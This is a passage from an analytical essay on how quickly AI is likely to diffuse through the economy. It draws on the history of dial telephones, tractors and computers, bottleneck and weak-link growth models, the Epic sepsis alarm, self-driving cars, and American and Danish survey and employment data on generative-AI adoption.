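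The evidence that this happened at AT&T comes mostly from company documents. Feigenbaum and Gross also used census records to compare cities before and after they switched to dial. The number of operators fell by nearly half, while telephone companies hired more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers. This confirms that a lot changed along with the switches, but it doesn't measure how long the need for those changes delayed adoption.

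The more ordinary explanation for the remaining sixty years is that machines saved little in small towns. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about a billion for 45,000 subscribers but only two million for 2,000. Operators therefore struggled in big cities but coped well in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the fifty largest cities in the data had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500. Cities without it waited for better equipment or for their populations to grow. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took 64 and 79 years from their first automatic exchange to the end of manual service.

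Accounting for price and quality shortens the ninety years considerably, to some unknown part of the first thirty plus the time that big cities needed after 1917. That is still a substantial delay, even though the company had strong reasons to move quickly.

### Waiting for a better version

Buyers may also put off a technology that is already worth having. Rosenberg (1983), in *On technological expectations*, argued that firms' expectations of future innovation shape their decisions to adopt, and that economists had neglected this. A firm that seems irrational for not buying a machine now may have good reason to expect a better one soon.

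The reasoning shows up in the formula for what it costs to own a machine for a year, which Manuelli and Seshadri use for tractors. Leaving out wear and running costs, it is

annual cost = p₀ − p₁/(1 + r),

where p₀ is the price now, p₁ is what the machine will be worth next year and r is the interest rate. Take a machine that costs $1,000 and saves its owner $300 a year, with interest at 5%. If it will be worth $800 next year, owning it costs about $238 for the year, and the firm should buy. If a better model will push its value down to $600, owning it costs about $429, and the firm should wait. The machine is the same in both cases, and it would pay for itself within four years.

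Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument. Expectations plausibly contributed to the slow adoption of electricity and computing, but neither work estimates how many years of delay they caused.

Rapid improvement makes a technology good sooner, but while it lasts it also gives people a reason to wait. For AI, that reason should be weak where a firm rents a model by the month and gets the next one automatically, and stronger for whatever the firm builds around the model. *The Diffusion Dilemma* describes this attitude in the AI industry, where people ask why they should work hard to make today's models useful if next year's will do everything.

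### How much of the old delay would carry over

Many of the long delays in the historical record include the years it took to make the technology good. This is clearly true of steam, and of any lag that Comin and Hobijn count from an invention that engineers still had to turn into a product. It is also true of hybrid corn before the mid-1930s and of most of the half-century that tractors took to spread. It is partly true of factory electrification, since many owners could not buy cheap power until after 1914.

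Once a good product is on sale at a good price, the remaining delays are shorter. Corn farmers took roughly four to twelve years. The computers that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied took five to seven years to show their full measured benefit. These cases are too few and too different to average, but they suggest a delay closer to a decade than to forty years.

How much of a past delay was spent improving the technology matters a great deal for one that improves quickly. If a forty-year delay consisted of thirty years of improving the machine and ten of reorganising around it, a technology that matured in three years would need only thirteen. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades is safe only if the split is closer to ten years of improvement and thirty of reorganisation. Faster improvement would not remove every other cause of delay. Farmers bought tractors partly because wages rose, which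 had little to do with better tractors.

Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that reorganising costs just as much when the technology is cheap and mature. AT&T is their best evidence, because in Feigenbaum and Gross's model a machine may not be worth adopting even if it is free. An office that has to change its records, training and lines of responsibility before it can use AI will still have to change them when the model improves.

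The reply is right about the cost, but people adapt faster when they have more to gain. Griliches found this for corn, and lecture slides by Stokey (2018) report the same for twelve industrial innovations that Edwin Mansfield studied. The time it took half the firms in an industry to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Firms moved faster when the innovation was more profitable and cost less relative to the size of a typical firm. If AI's advantage over the old way of working keeps growing, people should adapt faster, even without AI's help with its own adoption.

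But hybrid corn was easier to adopt than many technologies, because a farmer could plant it without changing much else, at least at first. Feigenbaum and Gross note that vaccines and antibiotics also spread fast and left the surrounding practice much as it was. They likewise expect AI to be adopted quickly for jobs such as detecting card fraud, where it fits into an existing process, and slowly where firms have to redesign the process. Telephone companies took up to two decades after 1919 to begin introducing dial switching in nearly all of the largest American cities, even though it was most profitable there.

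## Bottlenecks in medicine, criminal justice and driving

An organisation can adopt AI quickly and still produce little more than before, because AI may speed up only some of the steps in its work. A necessary step that stays slow is a bottleneck, and it limits the gain from speeding up the others. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the steps AI takes over are usually not the bottlenecks, because earlier technologies have already made those steps quick. Bottlenecks often stay slow because of regulation or some other outside constraint.

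### The arithmetic of a slow step

Suppose AI makes some steps of a job k times faster, and that these steps used to take a share s of the working time. The other steps take as long as before, and every step is necessary. Work that took one hour now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours, so output is multiplied by

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

If s = 0.6 and k = 10, an hour of work takes 0.46 hours and output rises 2.17 times. If AI did its steps instantly, the other 0.4 hours would remain and output would rise 2.5 times. Going from ten times faster to instant adds less output than the first doubling of speed. Narayanan's estimate that coding agents could make a software engineer at most one and a half times as productive is the same calculation with s = 1/3.

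In the example, the steps that AI doesn't speed up grow from 40% of the working time to 87%. In 1967, the economist William Baumol described a similar pattern across whole economies. As farming and manufacturing became much more productive, their products got cheaper and their share of the economy shrank. Sectors where productivity grew more slowly, including many services, took up a growing share. Because of this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, growth comes to depend on the work that is hardest to improve.

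### Weak links in models of growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built Baumol's observation into a model of automation in which machines do some of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, and when it is below one, every task is essential.

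Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, while everything else stayed the same. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Tasks automated without limit | Share of the economy | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
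|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | one third | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, partly because estimates of how readily firms substitute machines for labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that σ must be lower than those estimates. They also point out that the share of business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. One would expect this if computing power cannot replace the other things a business needs.

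A single worker's output rises by 50% when a third of the job becomes instant, because the worker spends the freed time on the remaining steps. Jones and Tonetti's calculation gives a gain of only 19%, but it assumes that nobody moves to other work, so the people who used to do cognitive work add nothing elsewhere. If some of them took up the remaining work, output would rise by more than 19%. The figure is a useful warning against expecting infinite output from infinite intelligence, but it is a poor forecast.

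Jones and Tonetti estimated how much past growth depended on automating more tasks. They had ChatGPT list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By ChatGPT's estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti then calculated that if machines had improved at their actual pace but had never taken on any task they were not already doing in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

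If that is right, better machines did little for the economy until they took over more of the steps. But the result depends heavily on ChatGPT's history. When Jones and Tonetti halved the rate of automation in that history, the minimum amount by which machines must have improved faster than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. With a gap that small, the guaranteed loss of growth also nearly disappears.

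They also used the model to project future growth. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at today's growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. Both simulations use historical rates of improvement, so we can't choose between them on the basis of history alone.

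Charles Jones takes the slow simulation seriously. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electrification, cars and computers did not change that long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) endorses this reading of Jones's work and adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Bayesian Investor, however, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks economists' forecasts differ so much from those of AI researchers mainly because of the weight economists give to weak links.

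### If AI can do every step

The limit in the first formula disappears when s reaches one. If AI can speed up 99% of the work, output can rise at most a hundredfold, but if it can speed up all of the work, output rises by a factor of k, however large k is. Similarly, in the model by Aghion and colleagues, when tasks are complements, growth explodes only if machines can do all of them. They get an explosion from partial automation only by assuming that σ equals one, which makes the slow tasks much less of a constraint.

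So the bottleneck argument must also assume that some essential steps will stay slow, which the arithmetic does not show. A step may stay slow because AI can't do it, because people won't let AI do it, or because it takes time whoever does it, as a clinical trial does. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Both tasks require physical work as well as thought, so the examples hold only if robotics continues to lag. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert. That claim depends on what AI can do, so a better model could make it false.

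In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything and one that never will are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth rises slowly in both, so several decades of modest acceleration would be compatible with either outcome.

Bottlenecks also slow AI's harms much less than its benefits. Jones notes that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do great damage. Someone who uses AI to hack the financial system doesn't need AI to be good at anything else. Even if weak links delay AI's economic benefits by decades, misuse could cause harm sooner.

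### Predictions about defendants, families and borrowers

Narayanan and Kapoor turn from economic history to AI's own record to see whether real bottlenecks are as hard to remove as the models assume. Their broadest evidence comes from predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict what someone will do and then making a decision about them. Courts use it to decide whom to release before trial, and counties use it to decide which families to investigate for child abuse.

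*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identified 47 potential examples of predictive optimization through a search of news stories, conference papers and data-science competitions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on that paper, later wrote in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most of these tools used decades-old statistics, usually regression on a small set of hand-picked inputs. Few used more complex machine learning, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that diffusion in such fields lags decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons.

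The 2023 paper suggests another explanation: newer methods often predict hardly any better than older ones. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, had access to 137 facts about each person. Researchers found that a simple formula using two facts did nearly as well, and so did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Much crime is spur-of-the-moment, and no method can predict it accurately. The credit-scoring company FICO tried complex models, found them only slightly better than regression, and kept regression because people could understand it.

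A lender or court that loses almost nothing by keeping an old method is a weak example of delay, like the farmers who kept their horses while tractors were poor. FICO's choice shows that institutions value being able to explain a decision, but not how long they would resist a much better method.

The institutions in these cases were not especially careful either. The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for decisions about release before trial, drew on data from 1.5 million cases in 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool recommended detaining too many people. Wang and colleagues also describe an algorithm that the Netherlands introduced in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. It wrongly flagged 30,000 parents, leaving some with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros, and the scandal brought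 down the government.

The criminal-justice cases support the idea that prediction was not the bottleneck. Computing a risk score takes almost no time, but a court still has to hold a hearing and let the defendant contest the score, and someone has to decide what to do about a high one. Wang and colleagues point out that a student likely to drop out may be failing or may be moving to another city, and the same intervention would not help in both cases.

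### The sepsis alarm

Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known medical example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, released the first version in 2018 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*), and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

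A common measure of such a tool is the AUC, the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study found 0.63. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* recounts that, at the usual alarm setting, the tool caught 33% of cases among admitted patients, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

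Narayanan and Kapoor blame the tool's failure on errors that are hard to catch in complex models with unconstrained inputs. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor suspected an infection. But the first version was a logistic regression, one of the old and fairly simple methods that they say cautious institutions prefer. The failure shows that a tool can do well in its maker's tests and badly on a ward. It is poor evidence that complexity was to blame or, since hundreds of hospitals had bought the tool, that hospitals wait for proof.

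Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own records. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the alarm set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

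The new version was better at every site, but false alarms remained common because sepsis is rare. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, about 35 of every 1,000 patients in the test developed it. An alarm that caught 21 of them also flagged about 60 patients who did not develop it. The burden is heavier when measured in individual alerts, because the tool produces a new score every fifteen minutes. Staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found about 24 false alerts for each true one at another site, and described that level as probably unsustainable in routine care.

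The bottleneck here is the attention of nurses and doctors. More accurate scores would help them, and so would a rule that silences repeated alerts, but computing the scores faster would not. Better AI can ease this bottleneck, unlike one created by a law or a clinical trial.

By August 2025, three years after the second version was released, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used the first. Boosted decision trees date from around 2000, so the method took two decades to reach this use, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Once there was a product, however, much of the spread took three years. The organisations that kept the inferior version are better evidence of institutional slowness, because their existing supplier offered a better one.

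### Cars and radiologists

Engineers have been developing self-driving cars for over two decades. *Prospect* magazine's account of the normal-technology view, like many others, says development took far longer than people expected because there were so many unusual situations. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. Waymo's cars were still not available on freeways or in snow when Newman wrote *Lab vs. Life* in 2025, but the company opened some freeways to passengers later that year.

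Scott Alexander, a doctor who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects that this pace is not a law of nature and reflects how poorly AI has learned so far. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If future AI learns as much from each hour of experience as a teenager does, he sees no reason why learning to drive should take it decades.

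He is right that learning to drive doesn't have to take two decades. But teenagers are the most dangerous drivers, and society lets them drive anyway. A company that wants to put thousands of identical self-driving cars on the road has to show that they are safe, which is a separate problem from teaching them to drive. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe.

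Better learning does not remove that requirement, although less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. Larger fleets meet the requirement faster. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, 1,000 cars need six years and 10,000 cars need about seven months. The wait is longest when the fleet is small, so the slow early years of self-driving do not imply that its later spread will be slow, but they do support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that real-world testing can hold up a technology whose errors kill people.

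The best-known forecast that ignored bottlenecks was about radiology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Aghion and colleagues also listed radiology among the skilled jobs that AI might automate. A decade later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

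Radiologists may have kept their jobs because reading scans is only part of their work. If it took half of a radiologist's day, instant reading would let each radiologist handle twice as many patients, but someone would still have to advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Cheaper scans might also lead doctors to order more of them. But Hinton's forecast could also have failed because the software was not good enough at reading scans, and the number of radiologists does not show which explanation is right. Radiology is therefore weaker evidence for slow diffusion than its fame suggests.

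### Doctors and lawyers who did not wait

Alexander's main reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor chose the wrong kind of AI. A hospital has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect its computers and train its staff before it can use a sepsis tool, whereas a doctor can use a chatbot on a phone. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He and his colleagues often type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether they have missed anything. He thinks the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption and the most cautious institutions have little effect on it.

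Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that most tasks are mundane even in dangerous professions. A survey by the American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. In 2024, about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think asking for a second opinion is sensible, since even an unreliable assistant can catch mistakes. They expect malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop doctors from handing the decision itself over to AI.

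The 76% and 12% figures are too far apart to be measuring the same behaviour. "Clinical decisions" can include looking up a dose, so the term is much broader than a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys may also have reached different groups of doctors. Both figures describe 2024, when the models were much weaker. Neither measures how often doctors followed the chatbot's advice or whether doing so helped patients.

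Alexander makes the stronger case about first use. Professionals took up a general tool in high-stakes work without waiting for their institutions, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that diffusion in such work will usually remain slow. But Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about output. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still has to see the patient, so even if every doctor did this, the number of patients a clinic can treat might barely change. In the formula, the gain is small when s is small, however many doctors adopt the tool.

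Alexander argues, however, that hours of use are a bad measure of importance, because a single conversation can shape a large decision. He cites the suspicion, denied by the government, that American officials used a chatbot to work out tariff rates in 2025. The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so the slow replacement of a hospital's sepsis alarm is weak evidence of how quickly AI will change AI research.

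## Surveys, usage records and official statistics on AI adoption

By November 2025, three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs. Computers reached the same share roughly ten years after the IBM PC launched. Yet in August 2026 Americans spent only about 5% of their working hours using generative AI. Both AI figures come from the same series of surveys. People who expect fast change tend to cite the number of users, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite hours of use.

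### Users and hours in American surveys

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) designed their survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* to compare generative AI with the computer. In 1984 the US government asked workers whether they used a computer for their job. The economists asked more than 10,000 people aged 18 to 64 nearly the same question about generative AI in August and November 2024.

NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports that in its August survey wave, 39.4% of adults used generative AI and 28% of workers used it for their jobs. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC was released, 20% of adults used computers and 25% of workers used them for their jobs. Overall adoption was therefore about twice as high for generative AI, but adoption at work was only slightly higher. The overall difference came from use outside work, where 34% of adults used generative AI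 in the two survey waves combined, compared with 5% for computers.

People who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than everyone else. To check for this, the economists asked a different online panel the same questions and got almost the same answers. The Pew Research Center, which recruits by post and includes some people without internet access, found in February 2024 that 27% of adults had used ChatGPT. The economists' figure, from later that year, was 29%, so any bias seems small.

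Hours of AI use are harder to measure than the number of users. People who used AI at work reported how many days they had used it in the past week and roughly how long they spent on it each day, in bands such as 15 to 59 minutes. About a third had used it every workday. From these answers, Bick and colleagues estimated that AI assisted between 1% and 5% of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor had quoted 0.5–3.5%. The 2026 journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 1–7%, and puts the share of adults using AI in late 2024 at 45%. The top of the range for hours has doubled from 3.5% to 7%, although all three estimates describe nearly the same months.

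The economists have repeated the survey about once a quarter. The latest results in this table come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The earlier ones come from TechInformed and *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

| Survey wave | Workers using generative AI for their job | Share of work hours spent using it | Time saved, as a share of work hours |
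|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 40.7% | – | – |
| January–February 2026 | 43% | 5.2% | – |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | 5.3% | 2.1% |

The August fall in use at work is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of a few thousand workers. Summer holidays or a change in who answered might explain it, or some people may have tried AI at work and stopped. One wave of the survey isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* mentions another survey in which use at work fell, and a Gallup series in which it kept rising. The share of adults using AI for any purpose barely changed, and was 60.8% in August.

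Survey estimates of frequent use also differ. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that about a quarter of AI users use it every day, which would be roughly 15% of adults. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, puts daily use at 30% of adults. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 28% of employees in a study involving Gallup used AI at least weekly. Bick, Blandin and Deming found almost exactly the same share among workers two years earlier, so comparing one organisation's early figure with another's later one could hide growth.

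Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured how deeply AI had spread within occupations. In four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they regularly did and then which ones they used AI for. The St. Louis Fed's summary of the same title (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half of workers use it. For more than 40% of tasks, at least 20% of the people who do the task use AI for it, but that share reaches half for fewer than 3% of tasks.

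People who do similar work often differ in whether they use AI, although most could access the same models. This supports the historical pattern because it suggests that many people are held back by skill, habit or an employer's rules rather than by what the models can do. Some people who don't use AI may have tried it and found it unhelpful for their particular version of the task.

### Why firms report less use than workers

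*AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that, in US Census Bureau surveys, 3.7% of businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% did in October 2025. The next month, the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share rose to 17%. It reached 24% by October 2026.

Changing the question therefore raised the reported adoption rate about as much in one month as a year of growth did afterwards. The choice of respondents makes an even larger difference. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. According to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69% said their business used AI.

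The low Census figures weight every business equally, so a restaurant with six employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000. Surveys of executives probably reach more large companies. Workers also use AI that their employers have not formally adopted. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, head of the storage company Box, who saw similar behavior in the early 2010s, when employees who disliked their company's software signed up for Box themselves.

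The level of AI use that a survey finds depends heavily on its questions, but rankings of where AI is most common are fairly reliable, since surveys of workers and firms produce similar ones. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares European workers' reports of using AI with official statistics on businesses, across 303 combinations of country and industry, and finds a correlation of 0.86.

Short-run changes in the official figures have already misled people. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that 11% of Americans were using AI at work, based on the Census Bureau's narrower question and weighting each firm by its number of employees. The share had fallen by a percentage point, and the article called demand surprisingly flimsy. Over the next year, the proportion of businesses answering yes to the broader question rose by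 seven percentage points.

In late 2026, businesses were still well behind their workers in adopting AI. This gap resembles the history of electricity and computers, and it matters because a worker can start using a chatbot alone but usually can't redesign a department. Executives don't expect businesses to catch up quickly. In mid-2026 surveys summarised by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a net 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years. Executives' forecasts are weak evidence, though, since few of them would have predicted ChatGPT.

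### Records of what people ask AI to do

AI companies can observe use directly instead of relying on people's memories. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations from August 2025 with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It also examined requests from businesses that had connected their own software to Claude.

The share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses using Claude, 77% of uses followed a pattern of automation, compared with about half of chatbot conversations. These results support the case for faster adoption, because users delegated more within months. But everyone in the data had already chosen to use Claude, so the rise doesn't show how quickly the rest of the economy is changing. It may also partly reflect a change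 in who was using Claude.

The same report found that, for complex tasks, Claude needs information that is often scattered across a company. Appel and colleagues think some firms may have to modernise their data and reorganise before they can supply it. The need for similar complementary investment delayed the benefits of electric motors in factories and computers in offices.

Usage records are also poor at showing which work AI does, because someone has to sort the conversations into occupational tasks without knowing who the users are. Bick and colleagues found that a study of ChatGPT had classified more than 15% of conversations as editing written documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes that category. A lawyer who edits a contract is preparing a legal document, but software that has only the text may classify the conversation as editing.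 When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

### One comparison, several verdicts

Whether generative AI has spread unusually fast depends on what one compares and when one starts counting. The first four rows of this table use the same milestone, when about 41% of American workers used a technology in their jobs. The dates and historical shares come from *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. Surveys found that 37% of workers used computers in 1989 and 46% in 1993, so computers probably reached 41% in about 1991.

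| Measure and starting point | Generative AI | Earlier technology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% of workers, from the mass-market product (ChatGPT, IBM PC) | 3 years | Computers: 10 years | AI over three times as fast |
| 41% of workers, from the first usable product (GPT-2, the home computers of 1977) | 7 years | Computers: 14 years | AI twice as fast |
| 41% of workers, from the breakthrough (AlexNet, the microprocessor) | 13 years | Computers: 20 years | AI one and a half times as fast |
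| 41% of workers, from the first usable product (GPT-2, the commercial internet) | 7 years | Internet: 6 years | About equal |
| Amount of use, seven to eight years after the first usable product | 5% of work hours | Electric motors: 10% of factory power | AI slower |

AI is about seven years ahead of computers from every starting point. That lead is huge if computers took ten years and moderate if they took twenty. Defenders of the normal-technology view can fairly say that headlines usually choose the starting point that makes AI look fastest. Still, AI is ahead in all three rows, which is evidence that first use at work has become faster.

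The last row is a rough comparison, because an hour with a chatbot isn't equivalent to a horsepower of motor capacity. But both measure how much of the work a technology does, whereas the other rows count anyone who uses it at all. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* compares the share of workers using AI with the share of factory power from motors, which makes AI adoption look faster than electricity's, though it looks slower when measured in hours instead of workers.

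Nobody can make the same comparison with computers, because the government's surveys in the 1980s did not measure how long people used them. A secretary with a word processor in 1984 may have used it all day, so computers could have done far more of the work when a quarter of workers used one than AI did when it reached the same share of workers. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* compares the 24% of businesses using AI in October 2026 with the 25% of workers who used a computer in 1984, but businesses and workers are different units, and a business can answer yes when only one employee uses AI.

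Price complicates all these comparisons. An employer had to buy a computer before anyone could use it, whereas people can try a chatbot for free on equipment they already own. Bick and colleagues point out that equal adoption therefore doesn't imply equal benefits. Someone who bought a computer in 1984 presumably expected a large gain, while people can open a free chatbot expecting very little. But low prices also remove an obstacle to adoption, so AI users don't face a long wait for the technology to become affordable, as factory owners did with electricity.

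### ChatGPT's first 100 million users

The most popular evidence for rapid adoption is a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than other well-known services. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter are of little use until a user's friends join, so they tend to grow slowly at first. Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. ChatGPT was useful from the first day, and anyone could try it.

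Two months is also too short to observe the slow part of adoption, which is people changing how they work. Someone who tries a chatbot out of curiosity counts as a user immediately, so the chart shows quick deployment and early curiosity rather than diffusion. Threads, a social network that grew even faster at first by drawing on Instagram's existing users, later proved somewhat disappointing.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT took roughly another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million, which suggested to them that the supply of early enthusiasts had run out. Later figures weaken this point because they show that interest lasted. OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly users in December 2024, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. The early chart is still weak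 evidence of how fast AI changes work.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026), who studies how people take up technologies, calls adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even". Vinsel describes a familiar sequence in which publicity makes people experiment, early adopters show others what works, and most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to use. This sequence fits the surveys well but, like the S-shaped curve, does not specify how long adoption takes.

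### Jobs and wages

Employment records so far show little sign that AI is reorganising a large share of work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, uses Danish government records to follow workers in occupations well suited to chatbots. It finds no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption, with enough precision to rule out changes larger than 2%. Lack of interest can't explain this result, because 41% of workers in those occupations had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023, according to *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025).

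In the United States, by contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Revelio Labs, a company that tracks careers through online profiles, repeated the comparison and found that by August 2026 the gap was 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for all ages.

The two findings are compatible. An employer that uses AI may keep its existing staff on the same pay and hire fewer beginners. A study of existing workers would miss that drop in hiring. But the American gap may also have other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and young programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI.

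*AI and the Two Margins of Work* looked for a wider effect in official US records of job gains and losses in 72 industries through the first quarter of 2026. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that predated ChatGPT lost 1.1 percentage points more employment for each additional standard deviation of exposure to language models. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. New workplaces did not create more jobs in exposed industries.

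The paper then uses an economic model to work out which changes these records rule out. If AI made existing work more efficient all at once, total hours of paid work would immediately fall by 4.6%, which would be easy to see. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would dip by at most 0.23%. The records are therefore evidence against a sudden change of that size, but they are consistent with both gradual diffusion and no effect at all. A smaller sudden change would also be harder to detect.

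Business formation may be responding to AI sooner. The same paper cites two studies in which industries where AI helps with starting a company saw 10 to 20% more new firms. Many of these firms are small, and a founder working alone with AI would not appear in payroll records. If the studies are right, some of AI's early effects are occurring in the kinds of firms that official employment statistics are slowest to record.

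### From time saved to work finished

Workers in the August 2026 survey estimated that AI had saved them time equal to 2.1% of all work hours. They had spent 5.3% of work hours using it, so by their own account the work they did with AI would otherwise have taken about 7.4% of work hours. Even if AI had finished all of that work instantly, total working time would have fallen by only about 7%. Larger gains require people to use AI for more of their work, which they may do if models improve.

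Using a standard model of production, Bick and colleagues calculated that the 1.4% of time saved in 2024 could raise productivity by 1.1%. At the same ratio, the latest figure for time saved would mean a gain of about 1.6%, or roughly 0.4 percentage points for each year since ChatGPT's release. That is more than the quarter of a point that computer hardware and software together added to yearly growth between 1987 and 1993. It would be an impressive start if people judged their time savings correctly and spent the time on further work.

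Both conditions are doubtful. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a representative survey of Korean workers, found that AI users saved 3.8% of their time but mostly used it to take things easier at work rather than to produce more. Low adoption doesn't explain this, since Korean workers had adopted AI about twice as widely as Americans. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that productivity gains in American firms' figures lagged behind those their executives perceived.

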